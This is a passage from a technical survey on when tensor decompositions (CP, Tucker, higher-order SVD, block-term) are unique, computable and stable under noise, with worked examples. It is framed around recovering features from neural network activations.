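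The guarantee does not depend on the coordinates within a mode. Multiplying one mode by an invertible matrix M changes each factor vector a_r in that mode to Ma_r and leaves the other modes unchanged. Invertible matrices keep independent vectors independent, so the ranks and k-ranks stay the same, and the new tensor has a unique decomposition exactly when the old one does. In Jennrich's algorithm, a change of basis in the first mode turns T₂T₁⁻¹ into M(T₂T₁⁻¹)M⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Doubling the first coordinate in the earlier example, for instance, turns the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (2, 0) and (2, 1), which are the same vectors in the new coordinates.

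A CP decomposition doesn't need a natural basis, which is useful because the residual stream of a transformer has no obvious one. Other ways of choosing factors depend on the basis. The singular value decomposition of a matrix generally gives different directions after a change of units, because vectors that are perpendicular in one set of units may not be in another. Sparsity also depends on the basis when it is measured by counting the zeros among a vector's coordinates.

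All of this assumes a single change of basis for each mode, applied to the whole tensor. If the basis changes in only one slice, a_r is no longer the same vector in every slice, and the tensor's CP rank may change. Renumbering the neurons separately in each layer of a stacked weight tensor changes the basis slice by slice, so it can alter the components.

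## What Tucker and block-term decompositions determine

The uniqueness guarantees for CP decompositions apply only when a tensor is a sum of rank-one components. A tensor from a network may not be a short sum of such components, because a factor in one mode may interact with several factors in another, or a single feature may occupy two or more dimensions. Tucker and block-term decompositions allow for these cases, but Tucker decompositions lose most of the uniqueness, while block-term decompositions can keep much of it.

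### A subspace in each mode

Take a Tucker decomposition with a P × Q × R core, so that the factor matrices A, B and C have P, Q and R columns. Choose any invertible P × P matrix M and replace A with AM. To compensate, multiply the core by M⁻¹ along its first mode:

g′_sqr = Σ_p (M⁻¹)_sp g_pqr

The new factors and core combine to give

x_ijk = Σ_s Σ_q Σ_r g′_sqr (AM)_is b_jq c_kr

M and M⁻¹ cancel in the sum over s, so the result is exactly the original tensor. Kolda and Bader write this out for all three modes, and *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models* (2014) gives the proof for any order. With a 10 × 10 × 10 core, the analyst can choose any three invertible 10 × 10 matrices, which have 300 entries in total.

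The columns of AM span the same space as the columns of A. Flattening the tensor along its first mode gives a matrix whose columns are all combinations of the columns of A. The ranks of the flattenings, one for each mode, form the tensor's *multilinear rank*. If P equals the rank of the first flattening, its smallest possible value, then the columns of A must span exactly the column space of that flattening. The same holds in the other modes. A Tucker decomposition of minimal size therefore determines one subspace per mode but no directions within it. *Efficient Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2014) reports that unconstrained Tucker decompositions "essentially only estimate a subspace of each mode".

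A subspace can still be informative. If a tensor of inputs by neurons by conditions has 1,000 neurons and the neuron subspace has 50 dimensions, all the recorded activations lie in that subspace, but this doesn't identify any feature within it. In superposition, even the subspace may be uninformative. The 4 × 4 × 4 tensor with 2s on its diagonal, from the previous section, has multilinear rank (4, 4, 4), so the subspace in each mode is the whole space, although the CP decomposition still identifies five directions in every mode.

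The ambiguity is harmless when the analyst needs only the reassembled array. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) look for directions in a network's weight space that affect its output on only some inputs. Learning full-rank directions would take too many computing resources, so they build each direction from a Tucker decomposition. They then perturb the network along the reassembled direction, which is the same for every choice of M.

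### The higher-order SVD

*A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000) describes the higher-order SVD, a standard three-step method for picking one of a tensor's infinitely many Tucker decompositions.

1. Flatten the tensor along each mode in turn, with that mode's index running down the rows.
2. Compute the SVD of each flattening, and use its left singular vectors as the columns of that mode's factor matrix.
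3. Multiply the tensor by the transpose of each factor matrix. The result is the core.

The columns of each factor matrix are perpendicular and have length one. The core is "all-orthogonal", meaning that any two different slices along the same mode have an inner product of zero. The slices along each mode are ordered by decreasing Frobenius norm, and these norms are the mode's singular values. When the singular values in a mode are all different, these requirements determine that mode's vectors up to sign.

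De Lathauwer and colleagues call the ordering "a convention" and treat orthogonality as a basic assumption of the model. For an analyst in search of a network's features, orthogonality is a convention too, since the tensor's true factors need not be perpendicular. Here is a small example in which they are not:

```
first slice     second slice
  [ 9  6 ]        [ 6  6 ]
  [ 6  6 ]        [ 6  9 ]

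= (2,1) ∘ (2,1) ∘ (2,1)  +  (1,2) ∘ (1,2) ∘ (1,2)
```

The k-ranks are 2, 2 and 2, which add up to the 6 that Kruskal's theorem requires, so these two components are the only ones. The angle between their vectors is about 37 degrees.

Flattening along any mode gives rows (9, 6, 6, 6) and (6, 6, 6, 9). The rows have equal length, so the left singular vectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The singular values are about 19.2 and 3, and the core is

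```
first slice       second slice
[ 19.1   0  ]     [  0    2.1 ]
[  0    2.1 ]     [ 2.1    0  ]
```

This decomposition is exact, but its first direction is the average of the two true vectors and its second is their difference. An analyst who treated these directions as the true components would report a shared pattern, a contrast, and four interactions between them, when the tensor is a sum of two components that don't interact.

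Like the matrix SVD, the higher-order SVD depends on the inner product. Suppose we double the second coordinate in the first mode. The second coordinates of the CP factors in that mode also double, giving (2, 2) and (1, 4). But the second direction of the higher-order SVD, converted back to the old units, changes from (1, −1) to about (1, −0.24).

A different problem is that equal singular values leave the singular vectors undetermined. A 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with 1 in positions (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) and 0 elsewhere has perpendicular factors and a unique CP decomposition. But both of its singular values are 1 in every mode, so any rotation of the singular vectors is equally acceptable.

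The higher-order SVD doesn't lose any information, so an analyst can still find the true components from its core. In the first example, multiplying the core's second slice by the inverse of its first, as in Jennrich's algorithm, gives a matrix with eigenvectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Using their entries as weights on (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives (4, 2) and (2, 4), which are the true directions. To save work on large tensors, analysts compress the tensor with a Tucker decomposition, compute a CP decomposition of the small core, and convert the resulting vectors back to the original coordinates. Kolda and Bader add that this may not save work, because fitting the compressed tensor may take more iterations.

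### Remedies and their assumptions

An analyst can replace orthogonality with an assumption that is more likely to hold for the true factors. The oldest idea is to assume that few factors interact, and so choose the matrices M that make as many core entries as possible zero. This works in the example above if the new directions don't have to be perpendicular, because a core with two non-zero entries there amounts to a two-component CP decomposition, and only one exists.

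But some cores can be made sparse whatever the data. Flattening a 4 × 2 × 2 core along its first mode gives a 4 × 4 matrix. If that matrix has an inverse, multiplying by the inverse gives the identity, which has 12 zeros among its 16 entries. *A Case of Extreme Simplicity of the Core Matrix* (Murakami, ten Berge and Kiers, 1998) shows that when the first mode is one shorter than the product of the other two, as in a 3 × 2 × 2 core, the analyst can still set nearly all the entries to values chosen in advance. For certain other classes of array, *Transforming Three-Way Arrays to Maximal Simplicity* (Rocci and ten Berge, 2002) shows how to produce many zeros by solving linear equations. Zeros in a core are therefore evidence about the data only if an arbitrary core of the same size could not be transformed to have them. Even then, whether the zeros make the factors unique is a separate question,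 as *Simplicity and typical rank of three-way arrays* (ten Berge, 2004) points out.

Zeros in the core are more convincing when they follow from a hypothesis about how the data arose. *When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (2013) studies documents in which each topic persists for n words in a row. With n = 1, the word statistics form a general Tucker decomposition with a dense core. In the limit of infinite n, each document has a single topic, so the core is diagonal and the decomposition is CP. For values of n in between, the persistence of topics gives the core a known pattern of zeros and symmetries, which makes the decomposition unique if the inverse factors are also sparse.

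Varimax, the most popular rotation in factor analysis, simplifies a factor matrix instead of the core. It maximizes the variance of the squared entries within each column of the rotated matrix, which favours columns with a few large entries and many near zero. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, worked out when varimax recovers the true factors. In their model the data matrix is, on average, ZBYᵀ, which is a Tucker decomposition of a matrix with a core B that need not be diagonal.

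Rohe and Zeng prove that principal component analysis followed by varimax recovers Z from enough data if the entries of Z are independent and their distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. If Y meets the same conditions, the method also recovers Y and B. Independent Gaussian factors have the same distribution after any rotation, so no method could recover them from that distribution alone. A variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time always has heavy enough tails, so checks for sparsity are useful.

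This partly answers Harshman's objection that a rotation to simple structure may return the same wrong factors every time. The rotation recovers the correct factors under stated conditions, and an analyst can check one of those conditions by looking at the tails. The independence condition is harder to defend for a language model's features, because many properties of a text tend to occur together, such as being a contract and being formal.

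A third remedy is to require the factor matrices to be non-negative, but this isn't enough by itself. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (Saha, Barbarino and Gillis, 2025) reviews and extends the extra conditions needed. The simplest is separability, which means that for every factor, at least one item depends on that factor alone. In the mode of inputs, every feature would need an input that contains no other feature. If all the factor matrices are separable and the core is as small as the multilinear rank allows, no other separable decomposition exists. A weaker condition requires only that the rows of each factor matrix spread widely enough over the non-negative region, but the analyst must then choose the decomposition whose core has the smallest volume, where the definition of volume depends on the theorem. The core can have negative entries. All these results are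 for exact tensors, and Saha and colleagues leave noise to later work.

The small example violates the extra assumption. Its true vectors, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are non-negative, but neither contains a zero, so they aren't separable. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the tensor itself as the core, do form a separable decomposition, and by the theorem it is the only one. Applying varimax to the higher-order SVD's directions also gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both methods return a definite but wrong answer. Non-negativity and sparsity both depend on the coordinates, so they suit a mode of inputs better than the residual stream.

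### Features with more than one dimension

Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a point on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The circle lies in the plane spanned by two directions, b₁ and b₂, in the space of neurons. An input about the day at angle θ adds (cos θ) b₁ + (sin θ) b₂ to the activations. Over many inputs, these contributions form a matrix of rank two. If changing the condition scales the whole circle, the feature's part of the tensor is the outer product of that matrix and a vector of strengths, one for each condition.

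A CP decomposition needs two components for this, and both have the same vector in the mode of conditions. As the previous section showed, two such components can mix freely. This freedom is appropriate because a circle has no natural pair of axes. The analyst wants to know whether the plane itself is unique.

De Lathauwer (2008), in *Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms*, introduced a format that keeps such a feature in one piece. A *block-term decomposition* is a sum of terms that each have low multilinear rank. In general, each term is a small Tucker decomposition with a core of its own. The best-understood version multiplies a matrix by a vector:

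T = Σ_r E_r ∘ c_r, with E_r = A_r B_rᵀ

Here E_r has rank L_r, so A_r and B_r have L_r columns each. If every L_r is 1, this is a CP decomposition.

De Lathauwer's simplest uniqueness condition, as Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, restate it, has three parts:

- no two of the vectors c_r are proportional;
- the columns of all the matrices A_r, taken together, are linearly independent;
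- the columns of all the matrices B_r, taken together, are linearly independent.

The decomposition is then unique apart from the order of the terms and the scaling between E_r and c_r. Jennrich's algorithm needs little change to compute it. When the combined matrices are square, T₂T₁⁻¹ again has the columns of A₁, A₂ and so on as eigenvectors, but the eigenvalue of term r now appears L_r times. Suppose the circle doubles in size between two conditions while a one-dimensional feature stays the same. The eigenvalues are then 2, 2 and 1, and the analyst can tell from the repeated 2 that one term has rank two, without knowing the ranks in advance.

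The result determines each matrix E_r as a whole. For the circle, this fixes the plane in neuron space and the point in that plane where each input lies, leaving only the axes within the plane free. Block terms therefore suit features that a list of single directions describes poorly. Chrisman and colleagues report that current dictionary-learning methods, which include sparse autoencoders, do poorly on features that form curved surfaces or other nonlinear shapes.

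A rank-two term can also come from two unrelated features. If both change by the same factor in every condition, they give a repeated eigenvalue, and the decomposition merges them into one term. Recording more varied conditions makes this less likely. Conversely, if a condition stretched the circle into an ellipse, its two axes would have different strengths, and the decomposition would split the feature into two rank-one components.

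The simplest condition also rules out superposition, because it requires the ranks L_r to add up to no more than the number of dimensions in either of the matrix's two modes. A Kruskal-style condition relaxes this for terms of equal rank. It is based on the number of blocks of columns that are always independent, instead of the number of individual columns. By itself, it guarantees only that the vectors c_r are unique, but if they are also linearly independent, the matrices E_r are unique too.

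For an 8 × 8 × 50 tensor made of rank-one terms and a single term with a rank-two matrix, earlier theorems gave generic uniqueness for up to 8 terms. Domanov and De Lathauwer's results extend this to 48 terms, and eigenvalue methods can compute the decomposition for up to 39. The mode with 50 dimensions must still have at least as many dimensions as there are columns, so the features can outnumber the dimensions in only two of the three modes. Yang (2013), in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions*, uses a counting argument to show that there are infinitely many decompositions if the terms have more free parameters than the tensor has entries. Yang also identifies cases of "partial" uniqueness, in which a tensor may have more than one decomposition but only finitely many.

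Attention heads give rise to terms of this kind, as "Tensors that the analyst builds from activations and interactions" explains.

### Approximate decompositions

Real tensors rarely have exactly low rank, so analysts look for a close low-rank approximation. Borsoi and colleagues describe finding one as tractable and well-posed for Tucker decompositions, but ill-posed and generally NP-hard for CP (see "How many components can be recovered, at what cost and under how much noise").

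The usual method is to compute the higher-order SVD and drop the directions with the smallest singular values. The squared error is at most the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. In each mode, the sum of the dropped squares is at most the squared error of the best approximation of the same size, because that approximation must drop as many dimensions. For a tensor of order three, the error is therefore at most √3 times the smallest possible. In a 3 × 3 × 3 example from De Lathauwer and colleagues, dropping one direction in each of two modes gives an error of 1.0880, compared with 1.0848 for the best approximation.

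An alternating method can improve the approximation by updating one factor matrix at a time, but Kolda and Bader warn that it may not find the best one. A good approximation is still easy to find. The main practical limit is the order of the tensor, because a core with 10 entries along each side grows from 1,000 entries at order three to 10 million at order seven.

| Format | What it determines | What stays open | Main conditions |
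|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | One subspace per mode | All directions within each subspace | Core no larger than the multilinear rank |
| Higher-order SVD | Perpendicular directions in each mode, up to sign | Whether these are the true factors | Different singular values and a chosen inner product |
| Tucker with sparsity or non-negativity | Directions in each mode | Whether the added assumption is true | Depends on the remedy, such as separable factors |
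| Block terms (matrix times vector) | Each term as a whole, with its vector and the subspaces of its matrix | Directions within those subspaces | No two vectors proportional, and independent columns across all the matrices |
| CP | Each component, with its direction in every mode | Scale and sign of the vectors within a component | Kruskal's condition or a weaker one |

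## How many components can be recovered, at what cost and under how much noise

Uniqueness results for CP decompositions differ widely in how many components they allow, and a decomposition can be unique even if no one can compute it. A cubic tensor of order three with side n = 4,096, a common residual stream width in language models, has about 69 billion entries. The table gives the largest number of components that each kind of result covers for a tensor of this size.

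| Result | Formula | Components | Which tensors it covers | Polynomial-time method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennrich's algorithm | n | 4,096 | Those with independent vectors in two modes and no two proportional in the third | Yes |
| Kruskal's condition | (3n − 2)/2 | 6,143 | All that satisfy the condition | Yes |
| Algorithms for generic tensors | just under 2n | just under 8,192 | Almost all | Yes, but the cost climbs steeply near the limit |
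| Algorithms for random tensors | about n^1.5 | about 262,144 | Those whose vectors are independent random draws | Yes |
| Generic uniqueness | about n²/3 | 5,593,314 | Almost all | No known method |

### Generic rank

Counting parameters gives the largest figure. A component has three vectors of n numbers each, but two of those 3n numbers only move scale between vectors, which leaves 3n − 2 free parameters. The tensor has n³ entries. Once r(3n − 2) exceeds n³, the r components have more free parameters than the tensor has entries, so the decomposition can't be generically unique. For n = 4,096 this happens at 5,593,316 components. That number is also the *generic rank*, the CP rank of almost every complex tensor of this size. Borsoi and colleagues give the general formula for cubic tensors, n³/(3n − 2) rounded up.

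Real tensors of a single size can have several *typical ranks*, meaning ranks that occur with positive probability when the entries are random. For example, both 2 and 3 are typical for real 2 × 2 × 2 tensors (*Real subrank of order-three tensors*, 2025). The smallest typical rank always equals the generic rank.

A decomposition can have fewer free numbers than the tensor has entries and still not be unique. For example, six components in a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor have 60 free numbers for 64 entries, but generic uniqueness fails. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014), in *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*, list this case with a few other exceptions and verify by computer that there are no more among tensors with up to 15,000 entries, which covers cubic tensors up to side 24.

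*Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2022) gives a general theorem for larger tensors. If the n × n × n tensors with r + 1 components form a set of the dimension predicted by the parameter count, and (r + 1)(3n − 2) is at most n³, then almost every sum of r components has only one decomposition of that length. For n = 4,096, the inequality allows up to 5,593,314 components, which agrees with the limit that Borsoi and colleagues report.

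An analyst can also sometimes prove that a particular tensor's decomposition is unique when Kruskal's condition does not apply. Chiantini and colleagues prove uniqueness for a specific 5 × 5 × 5 tensor with seven components, whereas Kruskal's condition covers at most six at that size. Their test needs extra information about the tensor's position among all tensors of the same rank, which is available only when the rank is fairly small.

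### Finding the components of a generic tensor

Sivan's algorithm finds the components whenever Kruskal's condition holds, so up to 6,143 components are both unique and computable. Not far above that number, uniqueness no longer guarantees that the components can be computed.

Many methods for generic tensors build a matrix from the tensor's entries so that each component adds the same amount to the matrix's rank. If these contributions don't overlap, dividing that rank by the amount each component adds gives the number of components. The simplest such matrix is a single n × n slice, to which each component adds 1, so the method works for up to n components. In 1983, Strassen found a better construction, a 3n × 3n matrix to which each component adds 2, which works for up to 3n/2 components.

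Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, used a whole family of such matrices, indexed by a whole number p:

| p | Rows of the matrix | Rank added by each component | Most components it can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3n | 2 | 1.5n |
| 2 | 10n | 6 | 1.67n |
| 3 | 35n | 20 | 1.75n |
| 4 | 126n | 70 | 1.8n |

The limit is (2 − 1/(p + 1))n, which approaches 2n as p grows but never reaches it. For any fixed fraction of 2n, the decomposition algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, but the matrix it uses grows rapidly as the number of components approaches 2n. With n = 4,096, the matrix has about half a million rows for 90% of 2n and more than 10³² for 99%.

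The algorithm also certifies that the decomposition it returns is unique. The best earlier algorithm for this problem, by Koiran, could recover up to 4n/3 components, or 5,461 when n = 4,096. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) credits Koiran with the first efficient method for generic order-three tensors that have more components than dimensions.

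Kothari and colleagues show that no matrix of this type can keep gaining a fixed amount of rank per component beyond 2n components. If the matrix's entries are instead polynomials of degree d in the tensor's entries, the limit is still n times a constant that depends on d. Other kinds of algorithm might handle more components, but nobody has found one that does.

The gap is much smaller at order four. An n × n × n × n tensor flattens into an n² × n² matrix, and efficient algorithms can decompose generic tensors with a constant times n² components. *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace* (2025) puts the number at about n²/√6 for symmetric tensors and proves it for n up to 21. An analyst who can choose the tensor's order may therefore recover more components by using a fourth mode.

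### Random components and Wein's evidence

The methods that reach 262,144 components assume much more about the tensor than generic results do. Generic results allow the vectors to cluster or tilt toward a common direction. A random model draws each vector independently from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the unit sphere. In 4,096 dimensions, two vectors drawn uniformly from the sphere are nearly perpendicular, and their inner product typically has a magnitude of about 1/64.

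The methods exploit this by giving a score to every triple of unit vectors x, y and z:

score = Σ_ijk t_ijk x_i y_j z_k

A true component contributes 1 to the score at its own three vectors. Every other component contributes about (1/64)³, or 1/262,144, with a random sign, and 262,144 of these contributions typically add up to only about 1/512. The highest scores therefore lie close to true components, and the difficulty is finding them.

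If the vectors share a direction, so that all the inner products are positive and about 0.1, each of the other components contributes 0.001. Together they contribute about 262, far more than the 1. A trained network's feature directions are not independent draws, and many may well be correlated, so the limit just below 8,192 is the safer guide for a network.

Even with random vectors, no known polynomial-time method recovers far more than 262,144 components, although almost every decomposition is unique up to about 21 times that number. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (November 2026) still gives n^1.5 as the number of components that efficient algorithms can recover.

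*Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) gave the first evidence that this gap is inherent. In Wein's model, every component uses the same vector in all three modes, and the vectors' entries are random signs (1 or −1). One component is slightly larger than the rest, which gives the algorithm a definite target to recover. Wein considered algorithms that compute each output as a polynomial in the tensor's entries. If r grows more slowly than n^1.5, polynomials of degree about log n recover the larger component almost perfectly. If r grows faster, even polynomials whose degree is a small power of n do no better than always answering zero.

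Low-degree polynomials capture many standard methods, including those based on eigenvectors, and for similar problems they have usually matched the best efficient algorithm. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that every efficient algorithm fails, but it isn't a proof. According to *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* (2026), finding a correct general statement of what such results imply about hardness is an open problem.

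If the larger component in Wein's model has a weight of 1.1 and the others have a weight of 1, the others contribute only whole numbers to each entry. The fractional part of each entry then immediately reveals the larger component, however many components there are. Moderate noise in the entries makes this method fail, so Wein regards the result as evidence of hardness only for noisy tensors.

### What NP-hardness implies

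Wein's evidence concerns typical tensors, but there are older proofs of hardness for the worst case. Johan Håstad proved in 1990 that computing CP rank is NP-hard over the rational numbers, and Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, extended this to the real and complex numbers.

Håstad's proof turns logic puzzles into tensors. Each puzzle has v true-or-false variables and m clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three statements about the variables to hold. The resulting tensor has size (v + 2m + 2) × 3v × (3v + m), and every entry is 0, 1 or −1. Its CP rank is at most 4v + 2m exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies all the clauses. With 10 variables and 20 clauses, the tensor is 52 × 30 × 50, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when 80 components are enough. A fast method for computing CP rank would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle,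 and so every problem in NP.

Hillar and Lim also show that finding even the best single-component approximation is NP-hard. Bhargava and colleagues describe a stronger result than Håstad's, in which Schaefer and Štefankovič convert any system of polynomial equations into a tensor whose CP rank is below a given number exactly when the system has a solution. Finding the rank of an order-three tensor is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as solving arbitrary polynomial equations.

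Unless P = NP, these theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that is correct for every tensor. They do not imply that tensors from trained networks are hard to decompose. The hard cases are tensors built to encode another hard computational problem, and there is no obvious reason to expect training to produce them. But nobody has shown that training avoids hard cases, so an algorithm's success on synthetic tensors is weak evidence that it will work on a network.

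An exact decomposition into 7,000 components proves that the CP rank is at most 7,000. To show that no shorter decomposition exists, the analyst needs a certificate, such as one of the uniqueness conditions or a matrix whose rank gives a lower bound on the CP rank. Because finding a shortest decomposition is hard, an optimizer's failure to find one with 6,900 components doesn't prove that none exists, since the optimizer may have got stuck.

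### When the best fit does not exist

So far the tensor has been an exact sum of r components, but in practice analysts usually want the r components whose sum comes closest to a given tensor. Truncating the singular value decomposition of a matrix gives its best approximation of any given rank, but a tensor may have no best rank-r approximation.

The standard example uses x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) in every mode:

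```
A = x∘x∘y + x∘y∘x + y∘x∘x

first slice     second slice
  [ 0 1 ]         [ 1 0 ]
  [ 1 0 ]         [ 0 0 ]
```

This tensor has CP rank 3, and the calculation behind Jennrich's algorithm shows why two components are not enough. Multiplying the second slice by the inverse of the first gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). If two components were enough, this matrix would have two independent eigenvectors, but it has only one, (1, 0).

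Now consider a sum of only two components, for a large number t:

A_t = t (x + y/t)∘(x + y/t)∘(x + y/t) − t x∘x∘x

When we multiply out the first component, its largest part is t x∘x∘x, which the second component cancels. The next part is exactly A, and everything else shrinks as t grows:

A_t = A + (1/t)(x∘y∘y + y∘x∘y + y∘y∘x) + (1/t²) y∘y∘y

| t | Size of each component | Distance between A_t and A |
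|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | about 100 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | 0.0017 |

(Size and distance here are the square root of the sum of squared entries. The size of A is 1.73.)

A sum of two components can therefore get as close to A as we like but never equal it, so any two-component fit can be improved. The *border rank* of a tensor is the smallest number of components that can approximate it with arbitrarily small error. The tensor A has border rank 2, one less than its CP rank.

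The components grow as they do in this example whenever tensors with r components converge to a tensor of higher CP rank. De Silva and Lim prove in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that at least two of the components must grow without bound and cancel each other. If all the components stayed bounded, some subsequence of them would converge, and the limit would have only r components. If just one grew without bound, nothing could cancel it, and the sum would not converge.

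The set of tensors with no best two-component fit contains an open region in every size from 2 × 2 × 2 upwards, so a random tensor has a positive probability of being one of them. At size 2 × 2 × 2, no tensor of rank 3 has a best rank-2 approximation, and this includes the tensor for multiplying complex numbers. Measuring error with a different norm doesn't help, because the same sequences converge under any norm, as de Silva and Lim show.

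An analyst could mistake the two large components for meaningful features. In the example with t = 1,000, a fitting program would return two very strong features with almost identical vectors and opposite signs. Neither is a part of A, and a longer run would return different, larger ones. Limiting the size of the components guarantees that a best fit exists, but the fit may then depend on the chosen limit. De Silva and Lim suggest accepting the three-term form of A as a "weak solution" in such cases, and they prove that every rank-jumping limit of two-component tensors of order three has this form. Tucker decompositions avoid this problem because a best approximation of any given multilinear rank always exists.

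Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz proved that if a tensor satisfies Kruskal's condition, its border rank equals its CP rank, so no sequence of decompositions with fewer terms can converge to it. This result applies to the exact tensor, but measurement or rounding errors can produce a different tensor that the result doesn't cover.

### How noise affects the components

Kruskal's theorem applies to exact tensors. If an analyst measures the tensor with some error, the theorem alone doesn't imply that a decomposition of the measured tensor resembles the true one. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, proved a version that does.

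A robust version of Kruskal's theorem replaces the k-rank, which counts two vectors as independent even if their directions differ by only a millionth of a degree. For a chosen number τ, the robust k-rank is the largest k such that every set of k columns forms a matrix whose smallest singular value is at least 1/τ, so the columns must be independent by a definite margin. If the robust k-ranks satisfy Kruskal's inequality, then every decomposition that has the same number of components and nearly reproduces the tensor has nearly the same factor matrices. The vectors in both decompositions must have bounded length, which excludes pairs of huge components that cancel.

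The error that the theorem tolerates shrinks only polynomially as n, r and τ grow. Proving this took some work, because the usual proofs of Kruskal's theorem go step by step, and in an approximate version the errors accumulate at each step until the tolerance is exponentially small. Even a polynomial tolerance can be very small at the size of a language model. A tolerance of 1/n², for instance, would be about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for n = 4,096, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

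The same paper gives an algorithm for noisy tensors, but its running time is exponential in r², so it can't be run with thousands of components. Kothari and colleagues' algorithm handles nearly 2n components, but they assume an exact tensor and leave noise to later work.

A more practical measure is the condition number, which *A condition number for the tensor rank decomposition* (2016) develops for CP decompositions. It is the largest factor by which a very small change to the tensor can be magnified in the components. An example with two nearly collinear factor vectors shows how large it can get. Take this tensor, where δ is a number the analyst doesn't control:

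```
first slice     second slice
  [ 1 0 ]        [ 1    0   ]
  [ 0 1 ]        [ 0  1 + δ ]

= (1,0) ∘ (1,0) ∘ (1,1)  +  (0,1) ∘ (0,1) ∘ (1,1+δ)
```

The two components have perpendicular vectors in the first two modes. In the third mode their vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 1 + δ), which are nearly collinear when δ is small. If noise adds ε to both zeros in the second slice, the tensor is still a sum of two components. Jennrich's algorithm finds these new components exactly, but their vectors in the first two modes have rotated from the originals by an angle φ with tan 2φ = 2ε/δ.

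| δ | Angle between the third-mode vectors | Rotation when ε = 0.001 | Rotation when ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4° | 0.06° | 0.3° |
| 0.1 | 2.7° | 0.6° | 2.9° |
| 0.01 | 0.29° | 5.7° | 22.5° |

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, an error of half a percent rotates both vectors by 22.5 degrees, halfway to the worst case of 45 degrees, where the two features are mixed equally. For very small noise of this kind, the change in the components is about 2.6 times the change in the tensor when δ = 1, and about 200 times when δ = 0.01. The condition number is the maximum of this ratio over all kinds of small noise, so it is at least about 200 when δ = 0.01. The robust version of Kruskal's theorem has the same problem, because τ must be about 200 before the two third-mode vectors count as independent.

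Noise does more damage if it adds 0.006 to one of the zeros and subtracts 0.006 from the other. With δ = 0.01, the second slice then has complex eigenvalues, so the tensor has no real decomposition into two components. Its CP rank is 3, and it has no best two-component fit. A fitting program would produce ever larger components that cancel each other, even though the true tensor is a sum of two components.

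The decomposition is unique for every value of δ except zero. Chiantini and colleagues point out that, more generally, where generic uniqueness holds, an arbitrarily small change can make a non-unique tensor unique while keeping the same number of components. But a tensor that is barely unique has a huge condition number, so noise determines which components are recovered. Two features that nearly always change strength together are therefore hard for an analyst to separate, even though a theorem guarantees that the decomposition is unique.

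According to *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite* (2019), the average condition number over random tensors is usually infinite. A few extreme cases can make an average infinite, so a typical tensor may still have a finite condition number, but an analyst shouldn't assume good conditioning. The condition number depends only on the components, so the analyst can compute it for a fitted decomposition and multiply it by the estimated error in the tensor. The product is a reasonable estimate of the error in the components if the noise is small and the fitted components are close to the true ones.

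### Choosing the number of components

All these results assume that r is known, but an analyst who has only a tensor must choose it. The CP rank of the measured tensor doesn't help, because continuous random noise in every entry makes that rank at least the generic rank with probability one. For n = 4,096, the measured tensor's rank is then more than 5.59 million, even if the tensor without noise has ten components. Analysts commonly use four checks to estimate the number of components in the tensor without noise.

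The simplest way to estimate the number of components is to fit the tensor with r = 1, 2, 3 and more components and plot the error. Ideally the error falls quickly until r reaches the true number and slowly afterwards, because additional components fit only noise. Real curves often bend gradually, and they can hide weak components. A component whose size is 1% of the whole tensor's, and which is perpendicular to the rest, accounts for only 0.01% of the sum of squared entries, though it may still matter for the network's behaviour. A good fit can also be degenerate. The two-component approximation of A with t = 1,000 has a relative error of only 0.1%, so the curve would suggest that two components are enough.

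**Core consistency** is a diagnostic from chemistry. The analyst fits a CP model with r components, keeps the factor matrices, and computes the Tucker core that best fits the tensor with those matrices. If the model is right, the core should have ones where all three indices are equal and zeros elsewhere. The score is 100 × (1 − D/r), where D is the sum of squared differences between the computed and ideal cores. A score near 100 supports the model, and a score near zero or below counts against it.

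Core consistency detects the degenerate fit of A. In the coordinates of the two fitted components, the exact core of A has 0 and 3 where the ideal core has two ones, and 1 or −1 in three places where the ideal core has zeros. So D is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, and the score is −300 for every t, however small the error gets.

Core consistency can't show that r is too small, because a best fit with one component always scores 100. It also fails when there are more components than dimensions. A five-component fit of a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor has a core with 125 entries, but the tensor supplies only 64 equations, so infinitely many cores fit equally well. The ideal core may be among them, but a standard least-squares calculation will usually return another. The diagnostic is therefore least reliable for networks in superposition.

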